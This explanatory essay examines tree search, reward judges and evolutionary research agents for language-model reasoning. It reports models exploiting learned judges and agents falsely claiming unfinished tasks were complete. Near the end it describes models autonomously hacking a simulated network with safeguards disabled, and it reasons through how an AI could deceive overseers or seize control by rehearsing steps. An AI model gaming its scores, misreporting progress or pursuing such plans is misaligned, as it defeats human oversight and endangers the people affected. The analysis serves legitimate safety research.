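DeepSeek's failures with process reward models and tree search, which became well known in January 2025, support a narrower conclusion than the one often drawn from them, that searches of this kind don't work for language models. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, once training rewards a model for scoring well with a learned judge, the model learns to exploit the judge, so developers have to keep retraining the judge.

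The tree search experiment copied the approach of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. A search guided by a value model found answers to training questions, and the team trained both the language model and the value model on those answers, then repeated the process. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so the team limited how many the search could explore from each point. The search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its weakness affected everything the search produced.

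These failures occurred in training, where a judge has to withstand constant optimization and also justify the computing power it uses. The report acknowledges that process reward models can help rank answers or guide a search, and says the failures it describes don't show that the methods are incapable of producing good reasoning models.

DeepSeek instead trained the model on whether its final answers were right, and the model learned to check its work and backtrack within a single long attempt. On competition problems from 2024, it solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens, and a majority vote of 16 attempts barely improved its result. The two models differ in too many ways to credit the whole gap to backtracking. But even without an external judge, a model still has to judge unfinished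 work to decide when to drop a failing approach.

Researchers have since returned to both ideas. *DeepSearch* (2025) built Monte Carlo tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It uses rewards for finished answers to update its estimates for the steps that led to them, and picks the most promising unfinished branch from anywhere in the tree instead of working down from the root each time. Component tests suggest that the benefits came from systematic exploration and from rewards for individual steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines step labels with final-answer labels. When choosing among 8 to 128 finished answers, its judge slightly outperformed the Qwen judge that Cinquin and colleagues used, although the Qwen judge had much more step-level training data.

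### Repairs for noisy scores

Surveys offer practical advice based on these mixed results. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, conclude that tree search works best when finished work can be checked reliably, and that more search can lower accuracy when a judge's scores are only weakly related to correctness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends beam search for hard questions with few samples, and Monte Carlo tree search only with a judge that is at least 90 percent accurate. Even 90 percent is too low for a long search that can't recover from mistakes, since at that accuracy per step it has only a 12 percent chance of completing 20 steps without one.

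A more constructive response is to make the scores less noisy. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found that a judge's scores for different correct solutions to the same problem varied widely, especially on hard problems. A search that follows such scores keeps switching between solutions and leaves many good ones unfinished. It also duplicates work, for example by exploring "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" as separate branches.

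Their method merges steps that mean the same thing. To reduce the noise, it averages the scores of two judges, and for GSM8K it also trains the judges partly on their own estimates at later steps, much as Xi and colleagues do. The policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per problem | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
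| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 | 38.2% | 6,510 |
| Best-first search, repaired | 85.2% | 870 | 38.4% | 3,040 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 | 37.4% | 59,000 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, repaired | 85.3% | 2,600 | 40.0% | 22,900 |

Reducing the noise typically added one or two points of accuracy, and most of the reduction in tokens came from merging duplicates. With these fixes, best-first search beat best-of-10 on GSM8K using nearly the same number of tokens. One point on MATH-500 is only five problems, so the smaller differences there mean little.

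Even without repairs, best-first search slightly outperformed best-of-n in this study. In the experiment by Cinquin and colleagues, it scored 46.3 percent on GSM8K, against 96.4 percent for best-of-8. The algorithm is essentially the same, but on GSM8K Wang and colleagues guided it with a judge that predicted eventual success rather than one trained on the correctness of steps. Other settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it does show that best-first search's large shortfall was not inevitable for models of this size.

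Another approach keeps the noisy scores but reduces the influence of each one. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces ranking with a random decision on each candidate step in turn. One judge estimates how likely the step is to be correct, and another estimates how likely the solution is to succeed after it. In the basic version, the program accepts the step with a probability equal to the product of the two estimates. If they are 90 and 50 percent, it accepts the step 45 percent of the time. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds several solutions independently and takes a majority vote.

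A step that receives an unfairly low score can therefore still survive, and an overrated step can't take over every solution at once. The second judge deals with steps that are correct but useless, such as restating the problem. In tests on mathematics, science, common sense and logic with models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy than beam search and weighted voting, with fewer tokens. The method doesn't correct the scores, though, and unlike the random walk of Rohatgi and colleagues, it never undoes a step. Their proof that the method's output stays close to the intended distribution assumes exact scores.

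### A guided search that wins

The best evidence against a general stall comes from *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They used three reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, including a small one from DeepSeek's R1 series. These models write tens of thousands of tokens per problem. The judge is a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input at the end of each step, so judging takes very little computation.

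In a preliminary test, a model solved a hard AIME problem in 6.2 percent of independent attempts. The researchers then paused 64 attempts midway and continued the highest-scoring one 64 times. Of those continuations, 87.5 percent reached the right answer. On another problem, the success rate rose from 1.6 to 39.1 percent. These are selected examples, and the researchers warn that committing to one partial solution can also produce confident wrong answers.

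Their full method, called Gambit, therefore runs 256 attempts side by side. Every 200 tokens, it stops the 16 attempts with the lowest average scores and starts new continuations from the 16 with the highest. At the end, it takes a vote weighted by the scores. The table shows accuracy on problems from the 2024 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The middle column is for an earlier method that uses the same judge to stop weak attempts but doesn't replace them.

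| Model | Majority vote of 256 | Stopping weak attempts | Stopping and replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 50.8% | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 55.8% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 56.7% | 56.7% | 58.3% |

Gambit beat the majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and test, usually by one to six points, and used fewer tokens every time. With the Qwen model on the tournament problems, it used 3.0 million tokens per problem instead of 7.6 million. Some of the gain may come from the weighted vote. For the two smaller models, stopping weak attempts was enough to get most of the improvement, so building on the best partial solutions contributed less than discarding the worst.

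Yang and colleagues found early scores too noisy to use, so Gambit waits until an attempt has 12,000 tokens before building on it. Each continuation must then add another 12,000 tokens before Gambit can build on it. On the 2026 AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model's median finished attempt was 35,800 tokens long, which leaves room for only two branchings in a row. The search prunes many times, but each answer results from very few choices about what to build on, so Gambit's success is little evidence that a search could build on its own selections for hundreds of rounds.

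## What changes when the work can be run and measured at every round?

A search that can run its work and measure the result depends less on a learned judge, and it can keep making progress for days. But a score measures only how good a program is now, so the search can still misjudge which programs are worth developing. It can also run out of good ideas, exploit a flaw in the scoring, or have to wait too long for each result. Because it needs tasks it can attempt repeatedly, it is much better suited to breaking into an unmonitored computer network than to carrying out a plan that gets only one chance.

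### Three sources of real feedback

A search can measure unfinished work directly, for example by counting how many tests a half-written program passes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores 46 long computer tasks this way, such as repairing a program that detects heatwaves in climate data. Each task is divided into subtasks scored between 0 and 1, and the task's score is their weighted average. The second version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 77 tasks, including 30 in which an agent has to reproduce the behavior of a hidden program from examples. Scores on these 30 averaged 0.22 when only complete success counted and 0.65 with partial credit. If a search used only pass-or-fail results, its candidates would often all tie at zero, whereas partial credit would show which had got furthest.

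Partial credit measures how much work is done, not how useful it is. Three queens on a 4×4 board can earn 75 percent of the marks even when there is no safe square for the fourth. Partial credit also requires knowing what the subtasks are. The benchmark's designers could write their scores because they had a working solution or a simulator for every task, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

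Another approach is to evolve complete candidates. The search starts with a program that already runs, creates modified versions, runs each of them and builds on the better ones. Every round ends with an outcome judgment, so the search never has to score an unfinished program.

A program can also use real outcomes to train its estimates of unfinished work. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It trained a neural network to predict the winner from positions partway through finished games. A tree search used those predictions to choose better moves, which produced better games to learn from. For AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that played only Go, DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale of playing strength. By the Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 210,000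 against the other. Search guided by judgments of unfinished games therefore played far better than the network alone.

Games suit the method unusually well because the rules provide a perfect simulator, every game has a definite result, and a computer can play millions of them. DeepSeek's attempt to copy the method for general text failed, as described earlier. But AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, applied it successfully to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Since a valid step may not bring a proof closer to completion, AlphaProof used its completed proofs to train a network that estimates how much of a proof remains. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

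Training on outcomes requires some successes. If the policy completes a proof once in 19 trillion attempts, there will in practice be none. For its hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and learned from those it could prove.

### Low scores on the way to better programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known system that evolves complete candidates. It keeps a database of programs and their scores, shows some of them to a language model, asks it for changes, and runs the changed programs. Among other things, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49.

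Scoring complete programs doesn't measure whether a low-scoring program could lead to a better one. Suppose two changes together would greatly improve a program, but either change alone makes it worse. If the model proposes each change once in 100 tries, it proposes both together about once in 10,000. A search that tries 80 new programs per round and discards every one that scores worse would need 125 rounds on average to find the pair. A search that kept the first change and spent a tenth of its proposals building on it would need about 14.

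A program that could lead to a better one may score badly, but so do many bad programs, and the score doesn't show which is which. A complete program is still unfinished work if the goal is a better program, and its score is only a rough guide to its value as a starting point. Evolution therefore reduces the optimist's problem but doesn't remove it.

Most systems respond by giving weak candidates a small chance. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, rank all N programs found so far and choose which one to modify at random. The program with rank r has a probability proportional to

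(N − r + 1)⁵.

With 100 programs, the best one is chosen 5.8 percent of the time, and the bottom 50 together are chosen 1.6 percent of the time. Selecting this way protects programs that score slightly below the best but does little for those that score far below.

How broadly an agent should search depends on the task. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared research agents on 18 machine learning problems. Always building on the best result worked well where improvements were common, but broader searches did better where improvements were rare.

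### Ten rounds of AI research

AI research is an important test because its results are often measurable and better AI could speed up further research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models two problems. The pre-training problem was to shorten the time eight graphics processors (GPUs) need to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. The post-training problem was to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at mathematics within a fixed training time.

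Each search began with a batch of new ideas, 80 for pre-training or 50 for post-training. The language model turned each idea into code, and the system ran the code as an experiment. In the next round, half of the batch were variants that combined the strengths of ideas that had beaten the starting point. For the other half, the system gave the model a random sample of earlier ideas and told it to propose something completely different. The share of variants then grew from round to round. After ten rounds, each search had produced 800 ideas for pre-training or 500 for post-training.

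| Problem | Starting point | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training came from a student in a Stanford course. The search's 0.6-point lead means little, because its best score was measured on the same questions used to choose among 500 ideas. On pre-training, the human record was about nine times faster than the search's result. That record came from a public competition in which people build on each other's entries, so it is itself the product of a long sequential search.

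Si and colleagues also compared their evolutionary search with best-of-n on the pre-training problem, using GPT-5 and 240 ideas for each method. The two methods performed about equally at the start, but evolutionary search was clearly ahead from its second round. This is direct evidence that building on measured results beats independent attempts, although it covers one model, one problem and three rounds.

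Over ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Opus found its best pre-training recipe in the last round, combining several changes to the network's design with better settings and an average of the model's recent versions. Sonnet found the 69.4 percent recipe in the third round, after discovering that a simpler training method worked better than the standard one. It spent the other seven rounds adjusting that recipe without further gains.

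All three models received scores from real experiments, so unreliable scores are not the obvious explanation. A search also stalls when good proposals become too rare. If one proposal in 20 beats the current best, a batch of 80 has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one improvement. That chance drops to 33 percent if the rate is one in 200, and to 4 percent if it is one in 2,000. Improvements usually get rarer as the work gets better, so even a search with perfect scores slows down unless the model can keep finding new ideas.

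However, each score reflected both an idea and the code that implemented it, so a good idea with broken code looked like a failure. When Sonnet implemented its own post-training ideas, 84 percent of them ran successfully, compared with only 42 percent when GPT-5 implemented them.

Si and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on the results of its experiments to improve its proposals. The average result improved, but the best result did not. On the pre-training problem, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. The model had learned to make safe suggestions, which raise the average but give a search little variety to select from.

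### Three days of evolution

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2, a research agent developed mainly at Meta, over a longer period. They used 30 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. The scores below are percentile ranks among the human competitors, averaged over the 30 competitions, so a score of 76 means that the agent did better than about 76 percent of competitors on average.

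| Version | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.0, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Independent attempts, eight GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolution with one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents measure their own results | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Full system, Gemini 3.1, eight GPUs | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The independent attempts gained about one point in the last two days, while the full system gained four. After 72 hours, evolution on one GPU scored almost as high as independent attempts on eight GPUs. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so small differences mean little, but the 11-point gap between evolution and independent attempts is substantial.

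AIRA2 was also among the strongest systems of early 2026. With Gemini 3.1, it reached 71.7 in three hours on eight GPUs. CobraAgent, the best competing system, reached 72.7 in 24 hours on one GPU, the same total GPU time. AIRA2 also beat the best published result on six of 20 research tasks in a separate collection.

Longer searches still bring diminishing returns. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the runs with Gemini 3.0, and it predicts that extending a search on eight GPUs from three days to 30 would raise the score from about 78 to 84. The formula assumes that the score approaches 100 with unlimited time, so it can't show whether scores would level off below that.

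Better proposals helped most at the start. AIRA2's agents can run code, read error messages and try again before they submit a new version. Replacing them with a model that writes each version in one go lowered performance by 5.5 points after three hours but by only 2.3 after 72, because evolution gradually made up for the weaker proposals. *ScienceFlow* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of MLE-bench by Toledo and colleagues as showing that sophisticated search methods add little when the operations that propose new programs are weak. AIRA2's result qualifies that finding. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say noisy scores may have hidden part of the benefit of such methods.

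### Lucky scores

A measured score can still be an imperfect guide to the real goal. On MLE-bench, agents choose among their programs by a validation score, calculated on examples held out from the training data. The benchmark then grades the chosen program on separate test data. Agents sometimes fail to choose a better program that they have already written. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing among the same programs by test score would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

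The fourth row of the AIRA2 table shows how this affects a long search. Each agent in that version split the data and measured its own results. Performance peaked early and then declined, as the optimist would predict, even though the system used no learned judge. The full system split the data once, hid the answers from the agents, and scored every program the same way on a separate machine. This improved the result by about 15 points after 24 hours and 20 after 72, and eliminated the decline.

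Testing programs on the same examples makes it less likely that a worse one will score higher. Suppose one program is right 81 percent of the time and another 80 percent, and each is tested on a different random set of 1,000 examples. The worse program then scores higher about 29 percent of the time. If both are tested on the same examples and disagree on only 5 percent of them, that happens about 8 percent of the time, because an unusually easy set raises both scores by similar amounts.

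Researchers had previously blamed the decline on overfitting, in which a search adapts to the quirks of its validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by choosing the final program first with the data that had guided the search, then with data the search had never used. The results differed little, and performance on the test data kept rising in both cases. They conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent measurement, but they expect true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

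This strengthens the pessimist's case, because a modest change in how the system kept score turned a search that stalled into one that improved for three days. It also shows how much can go wrong without that change.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Some high scores come from cheating or accidents. Early in the development of the pre-training task, several proposed designs let the language model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues had to rewrite the final test to reveal one token at a time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an error in an agent's evaluation code that produced perfect validation scores whatever the data, and they write that such errors end up "destroying all future progress".

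A false score does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single attempt, because one mistake among hundreds of experiments can redirect the rest of the search. If a program gets a false perfect score, the search is most likely to modify that program next, and its descendants inherit both the error and the score. They soon fill the top ranks, and the search rarely chooses programs with accurate scores.

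Hiding the answers and scoring programs on a separate machine prevents many such failures, but only those the designers anticipated. A score can also be accurate but incomplete. A program that schedules hospital staff might score well by saving money while leaving night shifts dangerously short, if nobody included safety in the score. Execution feedback greatly improves the measurement of success but adds no information about effects nobody measures, so it tends to produce the dangerous kind of judge described earlier, which is right about what will work but wrong about what is acceptable.

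Even an accurate score may apply only to the conditions of the experiment. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best recipes also work for larger models or other data. A search that depends on quick results has to use small experiments, so it may find improvements that exist only at that scale.

### The price of each round

Running the work usually takes far more compute than asking a model to judge it. Si and colleagues ran each pre-training experiment on eight GPUs for 25 minutes, so a search with 800 ideas would use about 2,700 GPU-hours if every experiment ran to the end.

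On demanding MLE-bench tasks, an agent that waits for each result before continuing can evaluate only 1 to 20 programs a day, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues. More GPUs allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last. If each result takes a day, a search can build on earlier results at most three times in 72 hours. If each takes a week, 50 rounds take almost a year.

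Slow measurement limits how far a search can go, even when its scores are reliable. A software search can run thousands of tests in an hour, while a search for a better way to run a school might need a year to get one result.

### Agents that think they have finished

Long tasks also test how well agents judge their own progress when they can't see a score. In the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues gave 17 models 90 minutes per task. The agent chose to stop early in 124 runs, and in 14 of these it had earned at least 0.75 of the credit but still had errors to fix. On one legal task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. But in 79 percent of the unsuccessful runs, the agent was still working when time ran out, so stopping too early was not the main cause of failure.

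The benchmark's second version gave 15 models, eight of them new, three hours per task. Whenever an agent claimed to have finished, the system checked the work and let the agent continue if the claim was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after 7 minutes, while its successful runs typically took 24 minutes. Across all models, 92 percent of claims came in runs that never passed. That figure exaggerates the problem, because an agent can make many false claims in one run, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 false claims per unsolved task. False claims also carried little penalty, so agents had no strong reason to be careful.

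With a reliable check at the end, poor self-assessment wasted time but didn't force the agent to stop. Progress often continued for hours. The average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end, and 42 percent of the solutions came after the first hour. Declines were uncommon, with only 65 runs finishing more than 0.05 below their score at the 30- or 60-minute mark, mostly in games and puzzles where a bad move can spoil earlier work. Still, 24 of the 77 tasks went unsolved by any model.

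These agents revised a single version of their work on each task, without a program choosing among many candidates. The results are therefore better evidence of how well an agent can recover from mistakes than of the effect of repeated selection. GPT-6 Astra's runs cost an average of $664 on tasks it failed to solve and $101 on tasks it solved.

### Which dangerous tasks provide feedback?

Hacking is the clearest example of a dangerous task with frequent feedback. An intruder usually learns at once whether a command has worked or an account gives access to another machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks where an attack normally takes a sequence of steps, so testers can count how many a model completes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview kept getting further in the institute's tests as it was allowed to use more text, up to the testers' limit of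 100 million tokens.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a harder simulated company network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

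Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If each attack took 500 steps and any mistake were final, the error rate would have to be below about 0.05 percent per step. It is much more likely that the model made many mistakes, noticed them and tried something else. An agent that is far from perfect at each step can therefore complete a long task if it can see its results and try again.

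An attacker has less freedom on a real network. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. When defenders are present, each failure risks detection. If each failed attempt has a 2 percent chance of raising the alarm, an intruder who fails 50 times has a 64 percent chance of being discovered. An attacker could avoid some of this risk by practicing on a copy of the network, but only if the copy is accurate.

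Other dangerous plans provide hardly any usable feedback. Suppose an AI system wanted to deceive its overseers for a year, or to gain lasting control of a government. It could see whether an official had believed a message, but not whether that brought the whole plan closer to success. A failed attempt would make people suspicious, so the next attempt would face a different situation. A search could rehearse such a plan only in a simulation, where the people would be learned models. It might exploit errors in those models, and the resulting plan could then fail on real people. The optimist's reply is strongest for plans of this kind.

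However, the system may be able to practice parts of such a plan, such as breaking into computers. In the earlier example, a plan with 50 steps and an 80 percent chance of success at each one works about once in 70,000 attempts. If the system could rehearse 40 of the steps until they almost never failed, only the other ten would depend on untested judgment, and the whole plan would work about 11 percent of the time.

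AI research could have an even larger effect, because it provides the kind of feedback that these searches use. Searches like AIRA2 can help build more capable models, which might then need less feedback to judge a plan that nobody can rehearse, such as a takeover.

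## Do stronger models make judgment of partial work reliable?

Stronger models are much better at judging whether the steps of a proof are correct. There is less evidence that they can tell which unfinished work will succeed, although in 2026 AI systems found several major proofs that required many good choices along the way. Judges also have to keep improving, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

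### What a better judge is worth

The pessimist argues that judging draws on many of the same skills as solving, so judges should improve as models become more capable in general. Even a modest improvement should matter a lot over a long search, because the chances of success at each step multiply.

The earlier 20-step proof, in which one proposed step in five is right and a single wrong step is fatal, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the judge answers yes or no to each proposed step, with the same accuracy a on right and wrong steps, and the program keeps the first step that gets a yes. The share of kept steps that are right is then

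0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)).

| Accuracy of the judge | Kept steps that are right | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 20% | 1 in 95 trillion |
| 56.2% | 24% | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 86.5% | 62% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 95% | 83% | 1 in 46 |
| 99% | 96% | 45% |

The second and third rows use the measured accuracies of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would make a complete proof about 120 million times more likely, and raising accuracy further to 95 percent would make it about 360 times more likely again. The calculation assumes that the judge is as accurate on early steps as on late ones, and that every correct step is worth keeping.

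### Grading proofs step by step

Both accuracies come from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models find mistakes in difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or used a result without proper justification. By this strict standard, 58 percent of the steps were right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were flawless.

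The researchers tested 29 judges. The score below averages a judge's accuracy on correct work and its accuracy on incorrect work, so a judge that guesses at random or approves everything scores about 50.

| Judge | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
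| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 66.8 |

The last judge is a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, a larger version of the one Cinquin and colleagues used in their tree searches. It did little better than guessing when judging single steps.

Weak judges failed mainly by approving wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong steps, which is 24.7 for GPT-4.1. Together with the earlier figure, this implies that GPT-4.1 approved about 98 percent of the right steps but caught only about 14 percent of the wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a judge with 36 billion parameters approved the step.

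Much of this evidence supports the pessimistic view. Models that were better at solving very hard problems were generally also better judges. Judging also seemed easier than solving. When GPT-5, Gemini and Claude assessed their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A judge may therefore not need to be as capable as the model whose work it assesses.

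More thinking time helped as well. When gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, switched from low to high reasoning effort, its harmonic mean rose from 61.5 to 74.6. But for a smaller version of the model, a majority vote among as many as 16 quick judgments barely improved on a single one. Voting would have corrected many random errors, so most of the errors must have been consistent ones, the kind that a search exploits.

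These scores measure whether the steps in complete solutions are correct. A judge could score 100 on this test and still be unable to tell whether five correct steps were likely to lead to a solution.

### Mistakes that are harder to catch

The 72-billion-parameter judge had done well on an older test, ProcessBench, where it scored 78.3 (again a harmonic mean) for finding the first error in a solution. On Hard2Verify, it scored 37.3. Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

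Better-written mistakes explain only part of this drop, because the problems in Hard2Verify are also harder, and 78.5 percent of them are open-ended, compared with about 10 percent in ProcessBench. A fairer comparison is within Hard2Verify, where GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught errors by Claude, the weakest of the three at writing solutions, more easily than errors by the other two.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a problem's difficulty from the effect of the strength of the model answering it. They had GPT-4o and 14 openly available models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answer about 4,400 questions with known answers and judge one another's work. To measure how often judges caught wrong answers, they used only questions that every model sometimes got wrong. One judge with 72 billion parameters rejected 68 percent of the wrong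 mathematical answers by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

The researchers attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, whereas a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason coherently from that mistake, so its solution looks good throughout.

A judge's usefulness depends heavily on how many wrong answers it catches. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the judge approves 95 percent of the right ones. If it catches 68 percent of the wrong ones, discarding the rejected answers raises the share of right answers from 50 to 75 percent. If it catches 17 percent, the share rises only to 53 percent. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o as the judge. On fairly easy problems, filtering helped a model with 9 billion parameters much more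 than one with 27 billion, reducing the larger model's lead from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. When the strongest models wrote the answers, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points.

Stronger judges were not always more reliable. On hard mathematical problems, their accuracy leveled off at about 65 percent even as they became better at solving problems. Judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one given, so they rejected right answers when their own was wrong. This happened in 39 percent of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The method helps little on problems the judge can't solve, which are where a long search is most valuable.

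The plateau may reflect only the models of the time. The judges did not include GPT-5, which scored about 90 on whole olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify. The pessimist's case depends on whether judges improve at least as fast as the models they judge, and neither study tracked this over several generations.

Even an accurate judge can approve mostly wrong answers when right answers are rare. Suppose one proof in 1,000 is right and the judge is 90 percent accurate on both right and wrong proofs, about as accurate as GPT-5 is on whole solutions. It would approve 90 percent of the right proofs but also 10 percent of the wrong ones, so only about one in 110 approved proofs would be right. A proof checker avoids this problem because it never approves an invalid proof.

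### Better prompts for smaller judges

A developer can also improve a judge without making the model stronger. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller, openly available models judged olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded. Average accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for a model with 35 billion parameters to 87.7 percent for Gemini. But the smaller models were much less consistent when asked about the same proof three times.

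The wording of the request mattered more than the choice of model. One strict prompt demanding step-by-step evaluation lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 percent because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. With ordinary prompts, the smaller models tended to repeat a flawed argument and accept it, or to fill a gap in the proof without reporting it.

Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. One of these uses the second habit by asking the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. With the strictest prompt alone, a 120-billion-parameter model found the actual error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. Nearly every error was caught by at least one prompt in a set of 12, but such strict prompts also rejected many correct proofs. The final method therefore combines 12 judgments from 8 different prompts and accepts a proof if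 at least 8 of the judgments are favorable. It raised the 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one collection from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, about the same as that of the frontier models.

This partly supports the pessimist, since small models evidently have judging ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The method also fits the finding that repeated quick votes hardly help, because asking different questions exposes different errors instead of tending to repeat the same ones. But the strongest model's average accuracy was only 11 points higher than the weakest's, and the best judge was still wrong about one time in eight.

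These tests also don't show how selection during a search would affect the judge's accuracy. The models didn't write the proofs to satisfy these particular prompts. A search that kept whatever passed the 12 judgments in each round would tend to keep proofs with flaws that most of the prompts miss, so accuracy on ordinary proofs probably overstates how well the method would work inside a long search.

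### Who chose the direction?

Finding a new proof requires judging which ideas are promising, so the mathematical results of 2026 are more direct evidence than tests of grading. First-hand accounts of three of these results describe very different roles for people.

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function connected with prime numbers equals zero. An employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to try it and, by Anthropic's account, left the mathematical choices to Claude. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the employee told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are instances of the model working on parts of the task. Thirty of them tried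 to develop new ideas and failed. Two developed the key ideas, with suggestions from 13 others. This work raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, but didn't prove the hypothesis itself.

The subagents had some feedback along the way because they could check their ideas numerically against zeros that mathematicians had already located. Such checks can show that an idea is wrong, but not that it can be proved or will be useful. Claude helped write a version in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, only after making the discovery. It therefore had to choose which ideas to pursue without a proof checker, but it also relied on trying many ideas that failed.

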